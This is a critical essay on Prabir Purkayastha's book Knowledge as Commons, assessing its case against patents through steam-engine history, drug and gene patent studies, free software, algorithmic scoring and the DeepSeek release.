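# Prabir Purkayastha's Knowledge as Commons and its view of digital technology

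## The book, its author and its view of science and technology

*Knowledge as Commons: Towards Inclusive Science and Technology* is a collection of eleven essays by Prabir Purkayastha, an Indian engineer, journalist and political activist. LeftWord Books published it in New Delhi in 2023, and Monthly Review Press published its own edition in 2024. Purkayastha argues that one person's use of knowledge doesn't leave less of it for others, that patents and similar rights still make it scarce, and that it should belong to everyone. He writes as a Marxist and draws many of his examples from India.

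He revised the essays for the book, but he wrote them years apart. The fifth chapter, *Restoring Conceptual Independence to Technology* (2002), first appeared in the journal *Economic and Political Weekly*, while the third chapter deals with the Covid pandemic. Other passages go back to an article in the journal *The Marxist*, where Purkayastha (2011), in *Science, History and Society*, set out his position on science step by step. After a short introduction the book has four parts, whose contents the economist Venkatesh Athreya summarised in a review for Frontline:

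- "Knowledge for All: Capital Versus the People" (three essays). Companies have turned knowledge into a monopoly, much of it knowledge that the public paid for, and the monopoly slows the growth of knowledge as well as access to it.
- "Paradigm Shifts in Technology" (three essays). Technology is a form of knowledge in its own right, and a newly independent country has to build up its own.
- "Mapping Public Interest Science and Technology" (three essays). Progressive movements should take the side of science and fight over its direction, as the Indian Left did before and after independence.
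- "Planning a Republic of Reason" (two essays). India's ruling party and its allies are attacking science and reason, and the country needs both to develop.

Purkayastha came to these subjects through his work as an engineer and activist in the power, telecoms and software sectors. He helped found the Delhi Science Forum, which campaigns on science policy. He is also president of the Free Software Movement of India, according to Common Dreams' author page *Prabir Purkayastha*. In 2009 he founded NewsClick, a news site that covers progressive movements, and he has since also written on artificial intelligence.

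Delhi Police arrested Purkayastha on 3 October 2023 under the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, India's anti-terror law, alleging that NewsClick had taken money to spread pro-China propaganda. He challenged the case in the Delhi High Court, and NewsClick's staff have consistently rejected the allegations, according to PEN International's entry *Prabir PURKAYASTHA*. The Supreme Court declared the arrest invalid on 15 May 2024 because the police had not told him or his lawyer the grounds for it, ThePrint reported in *SC orders release of NewsClick founder Prabir Purkayastha*. The prosecution continued, and PEN International still listed him as on trial at the end of 2025. In May 2026 the Delhi High Court quashed a separate case over foreign investment and money laundering, but the Enforcement Directorate, the government's financial crime agency, appealed, and on 6 November the Supreme Court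 asked him to respond, according to The New Indian Express' *SC seeks NewsClick, Purkayastha reply on ED's plea against quashing PMLA case* (2026).

### Pastures, formulas and property

A non-rival good is something one person can use without leaving less of it for others. The formula for a medicine is non-rival because, although each clinic that mixes a dose uses up ingredients, many clinics can use the formula at the same time. A village pasture is not, because the grass one family's cow eats is gone for the next family's cow, and too many cows will ruin the field.

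The knowledge commons is the body of knowledge that everyone may use and add to, and that no owner may withhold. Enclosure means turning a shared resource into private property. Historians first used the word for the fencing of common land. Purkayastha's earlier essay, *Knowledge and Science as Commons*, opens with an eighteenth-century English rhyme about this fencing, in which the law punishes people who steal a goose from the common but lets go the greater villain who steals the common from the goose. He considers the enclosure of knowledge worse than the enclosure of land. Landowners could at least argue that a private owner would stop overgrazing, but he points out that using a law of nature does not deplete it, and that wide use makes knowledge richer.

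The fences around knowledge are legal. A patent gives an inventor the sole right to make, use or sell an invention for a limited number of years. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. Purkayastha describes this exchange in an extract from the book, NewsClick's *Intellectual Property, Knowledge Monopoly, and the Rent Economy* (2023). Copyright gives the author of a text, a recording or a computer program control over copying it, but not over the ideas in it. Lawyers group the two with trademarks, industrial designs and trade secrets as "intellectual property". Purkayastha distrusts this grouping because he thinks it associates rights that mostly belong to corporations with the sympathetic figure of the lone creator. He cites free software, whose licence lets anyone run, study, change and share it, as evidence that large networks of people can build complicated things without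 fencing them off.

### Knowing nature and changing it

Purkayastha writes that under the older patent system, inventors could patent artefacts (things people make for a purpose), but nobody could patent knowledge of nature. The distinction between science and technology, which he discusses at length, therefore mattered in practice because it determined what could be owned.

He starts from what people are trying to do. Scientists want to know nature. Technologists want to build an artefact, and to build one is to change nature. Because the aims differ, so does the knowledge each requires. The law of gravitation holds in every place and period. An engineer needs laws like that and a good deal besides: rules of thumb, safety factors, the experience of earlier engineers, prices. In the 2011 essay his example is electrical cable, which manufacturers make from copper and not from gold because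 gold costs too much, a fact that appears nowhere in the physics. (He has the physics itself wrong. Copper conducts better than gold; silver, which beats copper and is also too expensive, would have made the point.)

Purkayastha therefore rejects the idea that technology is "applied science". He called the phrase inaccurate in a conversation with his publisher Vijay Prashad, summarised in Peoples Dispatch's *Rethinking our understanding of science and technology* (2023). Engineers often have to make something work before anyone fully understands why it works, so they are not only drawing out the consequences of what scientists have already found. The reviewer for The Wire quotes his description of this task, to "bridge the gap between what is known and what is not". Purkayastha traces the low standing of technology partly to education. Scientists came from universities where they had also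 studied philosophy, while engineers came from trade schools, so discussions of science and society largely left out the engineers' point of view.

Science and technology influence each other. Scientists discover limits on what technologists can build, such as the conservation of energy. Technologists give scientists new instruments and new things to explain. The telescope and the magnifying glass revealed unknown phenomena, and according to Purkayastha, the textile machinery of industrial England advanced the science of mechanics. This exchange has become much faster. A finding in genetics can now lead to a drug, a diagnostic test or a seed almost at once, which is one reason the old distinction between what people could and could not patent has become hard to maintain.

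Purkayastha sees science and technology as part of the society in which people practise them. They are "sub-systems of a larger system", in a phrase from the book that Athreya quotes. His best illustration for science is the calendar. Farmers in Egypt, India and Babylonia needed a calendar to know when to sow and reap, so people studied the sky, and astronomy grew out of that. A social need prompted this study, but it did not affect how the planets moved.

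Technology is more deeply social, because the maker's purpose is built into the tool. Where labour is scarce and expensive, a manufacturer will automate to save on wages. Where labour is cheap, automating just enough to maintain quality may be the better design. Equally competent engineers would be right to build different factories in the two places.

Purkayastha takes a position between two schools. Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to what it requires. He replies that social relations shape machines as much as machines shape them. Social constructivists hold that a technology takes its form from a series of choices by social groups. He accepts that there are choices, but objects that constructivists leave out class and treat technology as if it could take any form. He argues that in most fields only a few designs work well,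 and society chooses among them.

### Lysenko and "bourgeois" science

Purkayastha argues that science paid for by the ruling class is not necessarily ruling-class science, and he cites the career of Trofim Lysenko as his reason. He accepts that those who hold the money decide which problems get attention and use the results to strengthen their control over workers and resources. In psychology and parts of biology, he adds, ideology gets into the concepts themselves, as it did when writers used Darwin to justify European rule.

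Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who believed that plants could adapt to any climate and even change into other species. He dismissed genetics as "bourgeois". On 7 August 1948, at the end of a week-long session of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences, he announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee supported his theories, as deJong-Lambert (2017) recounts in *J. B. S. Haldane and Лысенковщина (Lysenkovschina)*.

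Purkayastha tries to explain why the idea appealed to sensible people. Early genetics seemed to give heredity far more weight than environment, which suited anyone who wanted to believe that the upper classes were born superior. Geneticists also worked almost entirely on fruit flies, while Soviet agriculture needed help quickly. The idea set Soviet genetics back by decades, he writes, and the plant breeders who raised harvests in the 1960s could not have done so without genetics.

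Purkayastha accepts that scientists may interpret a theory in light of their politics or philosophy, and that others may dispute the interpretation. For example, some physicists took quantum mechanics to show that the laws of physics describe only experiments, not an external world, and Marxists disputed that reading. But he warns against demanding that the theory itself be changed because of its supporters' beliefs. The Wire's reviewer reports the same caution in the book.

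This is sound as far as it goes, but the 2011 account treats the Lysenko affair gently. Purkayastha calls Lysenko an excellent plant breeder and leaves out the Soviet geneticists who were imprisoned or died for criticising him, whom the London Review of Books mentions in its review of *Freedom's Laboratory*. Lysenko's theory might well have lost an ordinary scientific dispute, even with a political label, but it won because the state removed his opponents. A warning against labels does not address that, and anyone who wants society to have more say over science, as Purkayastha does, needs to explain what society may not decide.

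### Is science neutral?

Renato Flores, a physics researcher, makes the sharpest criticism of this part of the book in *The Dilemmas of the Scientific Left*, a review for the magazine *Science for the People*. Flores thinks Purkayastha never decides whether science and technology are neutral. Purkayastha calls science "objective, dispassionate and natural" on page 15, but on page 151 he calls scientific knowledge "historically produced", and on page 156 he says racist scientists get skewed results even when they measure skulls. On page 100 he describes technology as partly the result of social choices, but on page 101 he says those choices come in only after the main shaping is over and affect an artefact's appearance more than its basic function. Flores answers that this clearly cannot be true of the computers behind the modern surveillance state.

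Some of the unevenness may come from putting together essays written over two decades (Flores makes a similar point about the book's repetition). But Purkayastha can also reply with his example of the calendar. People choose problems, and later choose what to do with the solutions, for reasons of money, power and need, but the laws they find hold regardless of those reasons. On this reading, pages 15 and 151 do not conflict, since the astronomy was historically produced and also correct.

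The skull measurements are a harder case for the reply, but it mostly holds. Calling a measurement skewed assumes that the skull had a real size, that the measurer got it wrong, and that someone else could measure it again. Purkayastha himself argued in 2011 that ideology in the human sciences has to be fought from inside those sciences, and Flores agrees with that advice. But the word "dispassionate" has to be dropped, because it may describe a law of nature but not the men who measured the skulls.

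The reply is much weaker for technology, as surveillance shows. It does cover the science involved, since the optics of a camera and the statistics of face recognition are the same under any government. But police forces buy systems that somebody has designed. A defender could add that a computer is a general-purpose machine and spying is just one of its uses, which is a fair point about computers but not about these systems. Of two street cameras with the same lens, one may count passing cars and throw the pictures away, while the other matches each face to a name and keeps the record for ten years. They differ in function, and that difference was settled when someone wrote the specification, before any officer could use either one well or badly.

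Purkayastha can't defend the sentence on page 101 by pointing to the small number of workable designs either, because both cameras work. He had already given a better answer in his 2011 essay, where he said that a tool embodies the purpose for which its makers created it and expressly rejected a "simple use/misuse model" of science. He argues there that Monsanto's insect-resistant Bt cotton reaches Indian farmers as hybrids so that the company can keep control of the seed market, since hybrids do not breed true and a farmer cannot usefully save the seed. In that case, a commercial interest has determined what the artefact does. The same reasoning fits the second camera well, but it is inconsistent with the sentence on page 101.

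## The case against private ownership of knowledge

In the first three essays, Purkayastha argues that society should stop treating knowledge as private property. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowledge is non-rival, so nobody loses it when others use it.
2. The public pays for much of the research that produces it.
3. Exclusive rights raise prices and block later work that would build on the protected knowledge.
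4. People would go on inventing without exclusive rights.
5. Therefore knowledge should be a commons.

Economists who defend patents often start from premise 1, because if anyone can copy an idea at no cost, the person who paid to develop it may never get the money back. Many of them also accept premise 2. In *The Market Economy, and the Scientific Commons*, Richard Nelson (2003) calls modern capitalism a "remarkably powerful engine of technological progress" and adds that it often draws on science that is largely publicly funded. So the argument depends mostly on premise 4, because if nobody would have developed a certain drug without a patent, there would have been no drug to share.

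Purkayastha objects to inventors' power to exclude others from using their inventions, but he doesn't deny that inventors may need to be paid. He suggests either a prize from the state or a royalty from every producer who uses the invention, whom the inventor could not refuse.

### From public grant to monopoly price

Purkayastha describes the capture of public research roughly as follows. A government agency gives a university laboratory a grant, and the laboratory discovers, say, a protein that a drug could block. Before the researchers publish, the university applies for a patent. It then sells the patent to a company or grants the company an exclusive licence, so nobody else may use the invention. The company develops a drug and, having no competitor, sets a high price. "The people pay twice," Purkayastha writes, once for the research and again at the pharmacy.

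In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 opened the way for private ownership of university research by letting universities and firms patent inventions made with federal research money. In a note to the extract in NewsClick, Purkayastha says that such inventions previously had to stay in the public domain. This is too strong, since federal agencies often held the patents and some had already begun leaving them to universities. The Act's supporters argued that companies would not spend money developing an invention if the government could also license it to their competitors.

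But the Act does not require universities to grant exclusive licences. According to *Corporate open source*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, most universities overinterpreted the law, thinking they had to own every employee's invention, patent as many as possible and license them for as much as they could get. Some of the enclosure Purkayastha blames on the law therefore comes from university policy, which a university could change on its own.

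The TRIPS agreement, in force since 1995, extended the system abroad by requiring members of the World Trade Organization to offer patents of at least twenty years in all fields of technology, including medicines. Poorer countries got extra time to comply. A company still has to apply for a patent in each country, but most governments can no longer leave medicines out of their patent law.

To support premise 2, Purkayastha cites Cleary and colleagues (2018), who found that the US National Institutes of Health had funded research associated with each of the 210 new drugs approved in the country from 2010 to 2016. Most of that research concerned the drugs' biological targets rather than the drugs themselves. This finding is good evidence that companies build on public science, but it does not show that the public paid for most of the work on any particular drug, because clinical trials come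 later and are expensive.

Purkayastha's evidence that private ownership of knowledge raises prices is weaker. He repeats a claim from Fortune magazine that Bayh-Dole pushed up the cost of medicine, based on the rise in Americans' spending on prescription drugs from $12 billion in 1980 to $179 billion in 2003. But over those years consumer prices in general more than doubled, the population grew, and doctors prescribed many drugs that had not existed in 1980. The spending figures don't separate the law's effect from these other changes.

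### Medicines, vaccines and seeds

Purkayastha judges patents by the bargain that first justified them. Kevin Crane, who reviewed the book for Counterfire, notes the irony that governments introduced patents so that society would not lose inventions, which an inventor might otherwise take to the grave or a guild might keep secret. The US Constitution likewise allows exclusive rights in order to promote progress, not because an inventor naturally owns an idea. On this view, a patent fails at its purpose if it restricts the use of an invention but doesn't lead to more inventions.

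AIDS drugs are Purkayastha's best example for the part of premise 3 about prices. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug treatment to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. The patented versions contained the same molecules but cost more than $10,000 in rich countries, and Cipla was not offering its drugs as charity.

Cipla could make them because India's Patents Act of 1970 let a company patent a process for making a medicine but not the medicine itself. A rival who found another way to make the same molecule could sell it. India gave this up in 2005, when TRIPS required it to grant product patents, but Parliament kept some limits. For example, a new form of a known drug has to work better than the old one to get a patent. The reviewer for The Wire calls the 1970 law "now-diluted" and treats it as a past success worth studying again.

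The dilution seems to have raised prices less than its opponents feared. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) reports a study by Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, who compared drug sales in India as patent decisions came in. Prices rose by 3 to 6 per cent on average, and the quantities sold hardly changed. The Indian government's power to control prices may explain this. An average can also hide a few lifesaving drugs that became very expensive. Still, premise 3 looks much stronger for AIDS drugs in 2001 than for Indian medicines as a whole after 2005.

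Oxford University developed its Covid vaccine largely with public and charitable funds. In the spring of 2020 it said that it would offer manufacturers non-exclusive, royalty-free licences for the pandemic, but it then gave exclusive rights to the drug company AstraZeneca. Kaiser Health News reported that August that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation had urged the university to take a corporate partner.

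The last step didn't follow, however. AstraZeneca promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and it licensed the Serum Institute of India to make it. It is fair to complain that the exclusive licence let one company decide who could produce a vaccine that the public had largely paid for, but that is a different complaint from monopoly pricing. According to Flores, Purkayastha complains more broadly that Indian factories make vaccines that Indians cannot afford, while patent owners in the Global North take most of the profit.

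Vaccine manufacturers also faced barriers other than patents. The American company Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but nobody brought a copy of its vaccine to market in the following year. A manufacturer needs equipment, ingredients and practical know-how, much of which a company can keep secret without a patent. Making vaccine knowledge a commons would require access to what companies keep secret as well as to what they patent.

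Purkayastha contrasts the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution, which raised harvests from the 1960s, with Monsanto's genetically modified seeds. On page 47 he says the earlier varieties came from public science and that there was "no price to be paid by the farmer" for using them, whereas a few corporations control the newer ones. Flores objects that the Green Revolution was always meant to keep poorer countries politically stable, so that Western companies could go on exploiting them.

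Even if Flores is right about the motive, farmers could still save and replant much of the wheat and rice. His objection does count against the idea that public ownership guarantees a public purpose. "No price" is also an exaggeration, because the new varieties needed fertiliser and plenty of water to produce high yields. Patents only partly explain why farmers depend on Monsanto for seed. Those who grow its Bt cotton hybrids would have to keep buying seed even if India abolished patents.

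### Watt's engine and the Cornish mines

Purkayastha's main historical evidence for premise 4 is the steam engine. He has used it since at least 2008, when People's Democracy published *Collaboration, Not Competition To Promote Scientific Advance*, an abridged version of a workshop paper he wrote with two colleagues.

Mine owners in Cornwall used steam engines to pump out their copper and tin mines, which kept flooding. The coal for the engines came by sea from Wales and was expensive. The older Newcomen engine wasted a lot of it because the cylinder had to heat up and cool down at every stroke. James Watt added a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented it in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800.

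Engineers measured an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot per bushel of coal burned. A Newcomen engine had a duty of 7 to 10 million. Watt's reached 18 million at first and later 26 million, according to Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001).

Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged a third of the money a mine saved on coal. Suppose a mine's old engine had a duty of 9 million and burned 1,000 bushels a month. Watt's engine, with a duty of 18 million, would do the same work with 500. The mine would owe Boulton and Watt the price of about 167 bushels and keep the savings on the other 333. Mine owners liked these terms at first but came to resent them, partly because the bills were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mine produced least.

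Purkayastha says that improvement almost stopped while the patent lasted and began again when it expired. The table gives the duty of Cornish engines in millions, with Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine for comparison. The figures for the 1790s come from Pole's *The Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), and those from 1812 onwards come from reports that the mine owners sponsored.

| Year | Average engine | Best engine |
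|---|---|---|
| 1772 (Smeaton) | | 9.5 |
| 1793 | 19.6 | |
| 1798 | 15.8 | 27.5 |
| 1812 | 19.3 | |
| 1820 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1835 | 47.8 | 91.7 |

The figures fit the first half of his claim fairly well, at least for the 1790s, but they don't fit the second half. Twelve years after the patent lapsed, the average engine was no better than in 1793. Nuvolari explains that the mine owners were so pleased to be rid of the royalties that they neglected their engines.

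The change came in 1811, when a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. It listed each engine's design, operating methods and duty, so that everyone could see which designs worked best. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a new high-pressure pumping engine and let others copy it. Nuvolari calls what followed "collective invention", a term he takes from the economic historian Robert Allen. In collective invention, competing firms share their designs and results, and each makes small improvements to a common model. This approach was especially useful for steam engines because engineers had no good theory of why one design burned less coal than another.

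So the rise in duty followed the sharing, not the end of the patent. Freedom to copy was not enough to make people improve their engines. The patent had lapsed in the rest of Britain too, but according to Nuvolari's later paper, *Data for engineering design*, mills in northern England kept to Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s.

Two details in Purkayastha's account need correcting. He quotes an estimate that fuel efficiency rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835. In the mine owners' reports, the average engine improved about 2.5 times between 1812 and 1835, and the best engine improved about 3.5 times between 1813, when its duty was 26.4 million, and 1835. Only comparing an average engine at the start with the best one at the end gives a figure close to five. He also says that those who made the later advances, "such as Trevithick", did not file patents. Trevithick did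 not patent his Cornish pumping engine, but he took out steam patents in 1802, 1815, 1831 and 1832.

Cornish engineers largely turned away from patents. By Nuvolari's count, Cornwall's share of British steam engine patents fell from 9.38 per cent up to 1812 to 0.89 per cent between 1813 and 1852. When James Sims patented an engine in 1841, other mines mostly avoided it, although the first one built performed very well.

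They could share designs because of how the industry worked. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when an improvement at one mine spread to the others. Mines hired engineers job by job, and a high published duty helped an engineer get the next job. The investors made their money from ore and the engineers from their services, so neither group needed to own the design. This supports premise 4 for people in that position, but it offers much less support in the case of a company whose only product is the thing others would copy.

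Several historians and economists reject the claim that Watt held back steam technology. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800 but say that the patent did not cause the delay. Many engineers thought high pressure too dangerous. Selgin and Turner argue that the patent may even have helped, since Trevithick revived a supposedly obsolete technology to get around it. According to a summary in Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), they also maintain that the law of the time did not allow patents on a general idea, so Watt's patent covered only a specific device, the condenser.

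Nuvolari reads the patent more broadly and says that Boulton and Watt refused to license it to improvers. His main example is Jonathan Hornblower, who built an engine in 1781 that used the steam in two cylinders and found his further work obstructed. By contrast, Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, argues from archives that the partners were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license.

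Selgin and Turner make a good case about high pressure itself, but it doesn't show that the patent did no harm. Trevithick's Cornish engine, the type responsible for the rise in the table, combined high pressure with a condenser. Before 1800 he would have needed Watt's permission to build it, even on the narrow reading of the patent. But the patent can't be blamed for any delay in the decade after 1800. Boulton also financed Watt because of the patent, which is evidence against premise 4 for the original invention, though not for the improvements.

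### The defence of drug patents

A drug company is in nearly the opposite position to a Cornish mine, because a drug costs a great deal to develop and usually little to copy. A company that spends $500 million on a drug and sells ten million courses of treatment must earn $50 per course, beyond the cost of making it, to break even. A competitor who copies the molecule doesn't have to earn that $50 and can undercut the company at once. Investors who expect this won't put up the $500 million unless the law keeps the competitor out for a while, so without that protection somebody else has to pay for the work.

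Purkayastha's own evidence is consistent with this defence. He cites the legal scholars James Bessen and Michael Meurer, who found that litigation over patents in the United States cost about twice what the patents earned, and $16 billion in 1999 alone. Software and business method patents did worst. Medicines were the exception, and together with chemicals they brought in almost two thirds of the revenue. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for the pharmaceutical industry, which supplies most of his examples.

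Purkayastha has two replies. First, he argues that patents direct research towards people who can pay. Companies studied obesity and baldness, he wrote, while the last drug developed specifically for tuberculosis was some thirty years old. (Regulators have since approved others, including pretomanid in 2019, which a non-profit developed.) Second, he argues that partnerships between public bodies and companies had brought the cost of developing a drug for neglected diseases below $50 million, against the $500 million that the industry claimed. Such partnerships are a real alternative, but governments would have to fund them on a far larger scale to replace patents for cancer or heart drugs.

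Patents may also affect how soon an existing drug reaches patients. Cockburn and colleagues tracked 642 new drugs in up to 76 countries from 1983 to 2002 and found that long delays were normal. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale in Egypt twelve years after its approval in the United States. Within a decade, 45 per cent of the drugs had reached ten countries or fewer.

Cockburn and colleagues then compared countries and periods with different laws, allowing for differences in wealth and population. Moving from no product patents to long ones cut the delay by about 55 per cent. The effect was as large in poor and middle-income countries as in rich ones, though short product patents made no difference. Price controls lengthened the delay by about 25 per cent, and by more than 80 per cent under a method meant to separate their effect from the reasons countries adopt them.

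This is probably because the first seller in a country has to get the drug registered, set up distribution and teach doctors about it. Without a patent, a competitor can wait until that is done and then enter cheaply. This is a serious problem for premise 3, because an exclusive right can sometimes widen access by bringing a drug to a country earlier.

But a launch is only a drug's first appearance on a market, and it does little for patients who can't afford the drug. The study isn't evidence against premise 4 either. Cockburn and colleagues themselves say that patents in low-income countries probably add little incentive to invent most drugs, because those countries make up a small part of the world market. A government could also pay for registration and distribution directly, as Purkayastha would presumably prefer.

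### Two studies of human genes

Economists have used the human genome to test the other part of premise 3, that exclusive rights block later research. The public Human Genome Project placed every gene it sequenced in the public domain. Celera, a private company, sequenced the genome at the same time. From 2001 to 2003, it used contracts to protect the genes it had sequenced but the public project had not. Academic researchers could use the data for free, but companies had to pay, and to negotiate a licence for any product. The protection on a gene ended once the public project had sequenced it.

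Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with other genes. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 scientific publications, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and laboratories had used about 3 per cent of the Celera genes in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. The Celera genes might have been less promising, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased when its protection ended, and whether genes that Celera had held for longer did worse. She concluded that the protection had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

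That supports premise 3, though Williams herself adds a qualification. Celera's arrival may have sped up the whole effort, since the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after the company announced its plans. If Celera entered the race only because it expected exclusive rights, those rights may have done more good than harm overall. Williams suggests a lump-sum payment might have worked better, which is close to Purkayastha's idea of prizes.

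Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, studied actual patents on human genes and reached a different result. They compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in rejected applications. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so whether an applicant got a patent depended partly on luck. On average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or products.

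The two results are compatible because Celera used contracts rather than a patent to restrict what companies could do with its data. The patent office, by contrast, publishes the gene sequences in the patents it grants. Patents may have deterred fewer people because anyone could read them and their owners seldom sued researchers. If so, premise 3 is true of only some exclusive rights, and the old bargain over disclosure still had some value.

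## From free software to data and artificial intelligence

*Knowledge as Commons* contains little about digital technology. The book presents free software as a model for cooperative research, according to The Wire's *Keeping the Global Struggle Alive for Freeing Up the Commons*. But Flores complains that it gives almost no detail on how the free software movement works today, although Purkayastha takes part in it. Neither review, nor Crane's, describes an essay on data or AI in the book. Purkayastha has written about those subjects in separate articles, and most links between those articles and the book are inferences.

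### Using copyright to keep code shared

Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can read and change. A company that sells a program usually supplies only the version a computer runs and keeps the source code secret. In 1983 the American programmer Richard Stallman started work on a free operating system called GNU. To keep it free, he wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL), as Anvil's *The Decline of the Copyleft Free Software Movement and Its Ideological Limitations* recounts.

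The author of a program holds the copyright, so nobody else may copy or change it without permission. Under the GPL, the author gives everyone permission to run, study, change and share the program, on the condition that anyone who distributes a changed version releases it under the GPL too, with its source code. Programmers call this arrangement "copyleft". If a company adds a better search function to a GPL program, it may sell the result, but it must give its customers the source code and let them pass it on. If the company refuses to hand over the code, it loses its permission, and the author can sue it for breach of copyright.

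Copyleft therefore depends on the law it works against. If a government abolished copyright, anyone could copy a program, but nobody could make a company reveal its source code. Purkayastha says that free software programmers use copyright "to subvert the copyright regime". He adds that a licence is not enough to deal with patents, and mentions two responses, publishing an invention openly or patenting it and then licensing it on terms like the GPL's.

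Purkayastha treats free software as proof that a commons can produce complicated technology. In his view, programmers working together "without so-called material incentives" have written far better software than rich companies working alone. He wants other fields to use the same method. His examples are CAMBIA, an Australian institute that shares tools for modifying plants under a "protected commons" licence, and an Indian government programme to find tuberculosis drugs through open collaboration. He accepts that software may be a special case because it costs little to copy.

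The basic claim is right. Linux, a GPL program at the core of most internet servers and every Android phone, is as complicated as anything a single company has built, and no owner can withhold it. But technology companies now pay employees to write most of its code. Those companies make their money from chips, phones and advertising, so they gain from a shared system much as investors in Cornish mines gained from shared engine designs. Linux is good evidence that people will invent without exclusive rights when they can earn money from something else.

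Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, give a gloomier account of this history. Volunteers hoped that free software would give everyone a fair chance, but they built the foundations of the largest technology companies, and many of them earned nothing directly. The GPL allowed this because a company that changes a GPL program and runs it only on its own servers has not distributed it, and so does not have to share the changes.

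### Scores that repeat the past

Purkayastha wrote about data in *Machines (algorithms) are already deciding our future*, a short NewsClick article that the civil society publication Spotlight on Sustainable Development reprinted in abridged form. The article dates from 2016 or later, since it describes Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published that year, as a recent book. Purkayastha is worried about the programs that already help decide who gets a loan, a job or a college place, and how long a convict spends in prison. He dismisses the fear of super-intelligent robots.

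Such a program predicts the future from the past. Its designers look for what people who succeeded before had in common, and rank new applicants by how closely they match. Purkayastha compares this to driving while looking only in the rear-view mirror. If a society has held back Dalits (the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy), Muslims or African Americans, few of them will be among the past successes, and the program will give low scores to new applicants from these groups.

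Leaving race or caste out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because other facts stand in for it. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from the north of a city, of whom 80 are Dalits, and 100 from the south, of whom 20 are Dalits. The bank has mostly lent to people from the south, so its program approves everyone from the south and nobody from the north. It therefore approves 20 per cent of the Dalits and 80 per cent of the other applicants, even though it has no data on caste. Purkayastha's own example is an American program that estimated the risk of reoffending from address, family, education and income, which together served as a proxy for race.

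Purkayastha proposes that algorithms be auditable, so that people can see what a program does and find out why it reached a decision. Trade secrets make this difficult. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score even though the company that sold it would not reveal the formula. Purkayastha doesn't make the connection, but this is enclosure in the book's sense, and it harms a defendant rather than a customer.

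But an audit would catch less than he hopes. To find the disparity in the bank's loans, an auditor has to know the applicants' caste, which the bank may never have recorded. And if people in the north do default more often because they are poorer, the auditor will find that the program is accurate. Someone still has to decide whether the bank should lend to them, which is a question of justice that an auditor can't settle by inspecting the code.

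### DeepSeek and its price

DeepSeek is a small Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January.

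Three weeks later, Purkayastha (2025) celebrated the release in *DeepSeek's Deep Shock to the US AI Behemoths*, published in People's Democracy, the weekly paper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist). He wrote that DeepSeek had matched the American companies at 3 to 5 per cent of their cost. He credited "clever engineering" rather than new mathematics or large amounts of money and computing power. DeepSeek had also worked with H800 chips, which the American chipmaker Nvidia had slowed down so that it could sell them to China under US export rules. DeepSeek then let anyone download the models' weights, the numbers set during training, under the permissive MIT licence, and explained its methods in two technical reports.

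Purkayastha writes that Nvidia lost nearly $600 million in a day, but he meant billions. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the loss at $589 billion.

His claim that DeepSeek spent "under $6 million" uses a figure from the company's report on V3. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This sum covers only V3's training, not the earlier research and experiments, and is based on renting the chips rather than buying them. Mok considers it unfair to compare the sum with what American companies spend on chips and data centres, as many people did, though he calls the model a significant achievement.

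Purkayastha praises DeepSeek for the same things he praises in free software (a small team, published methods, and a licence that lets anyone use the product). It is therefore reasonable to read the article as applying the book's argument, though he doesn't call DeepSeek a commons.

### What happened to his predictions

The article predicts a major correction in Nvidia's share price, more competitors in AI and the failure of technology sanctions. It also asks whether the industry still needs its planned data centres.

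He was wrong about Nvidia. The shares recovered about 9 per cent the next day, and the company's value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, up from about $3.5 trillion before the fall. Most of its revenue now comes from chips for data centres.

So companies built data centres too. Sinha (2026) reported in *Progress for Whom?* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it because of AI. Mok had mentioned a possible reason at the time, the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. If an answer takes a tenth of the computing it used to, and people ask for twenty times as many answers, total computing doubles.

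Purkayastha's claim about engineering is better supported. Mok also credits DeepSeek with working around its limited hardware through careful optimisation. But finding such improvements takes computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure excluded the cost of those experiments.

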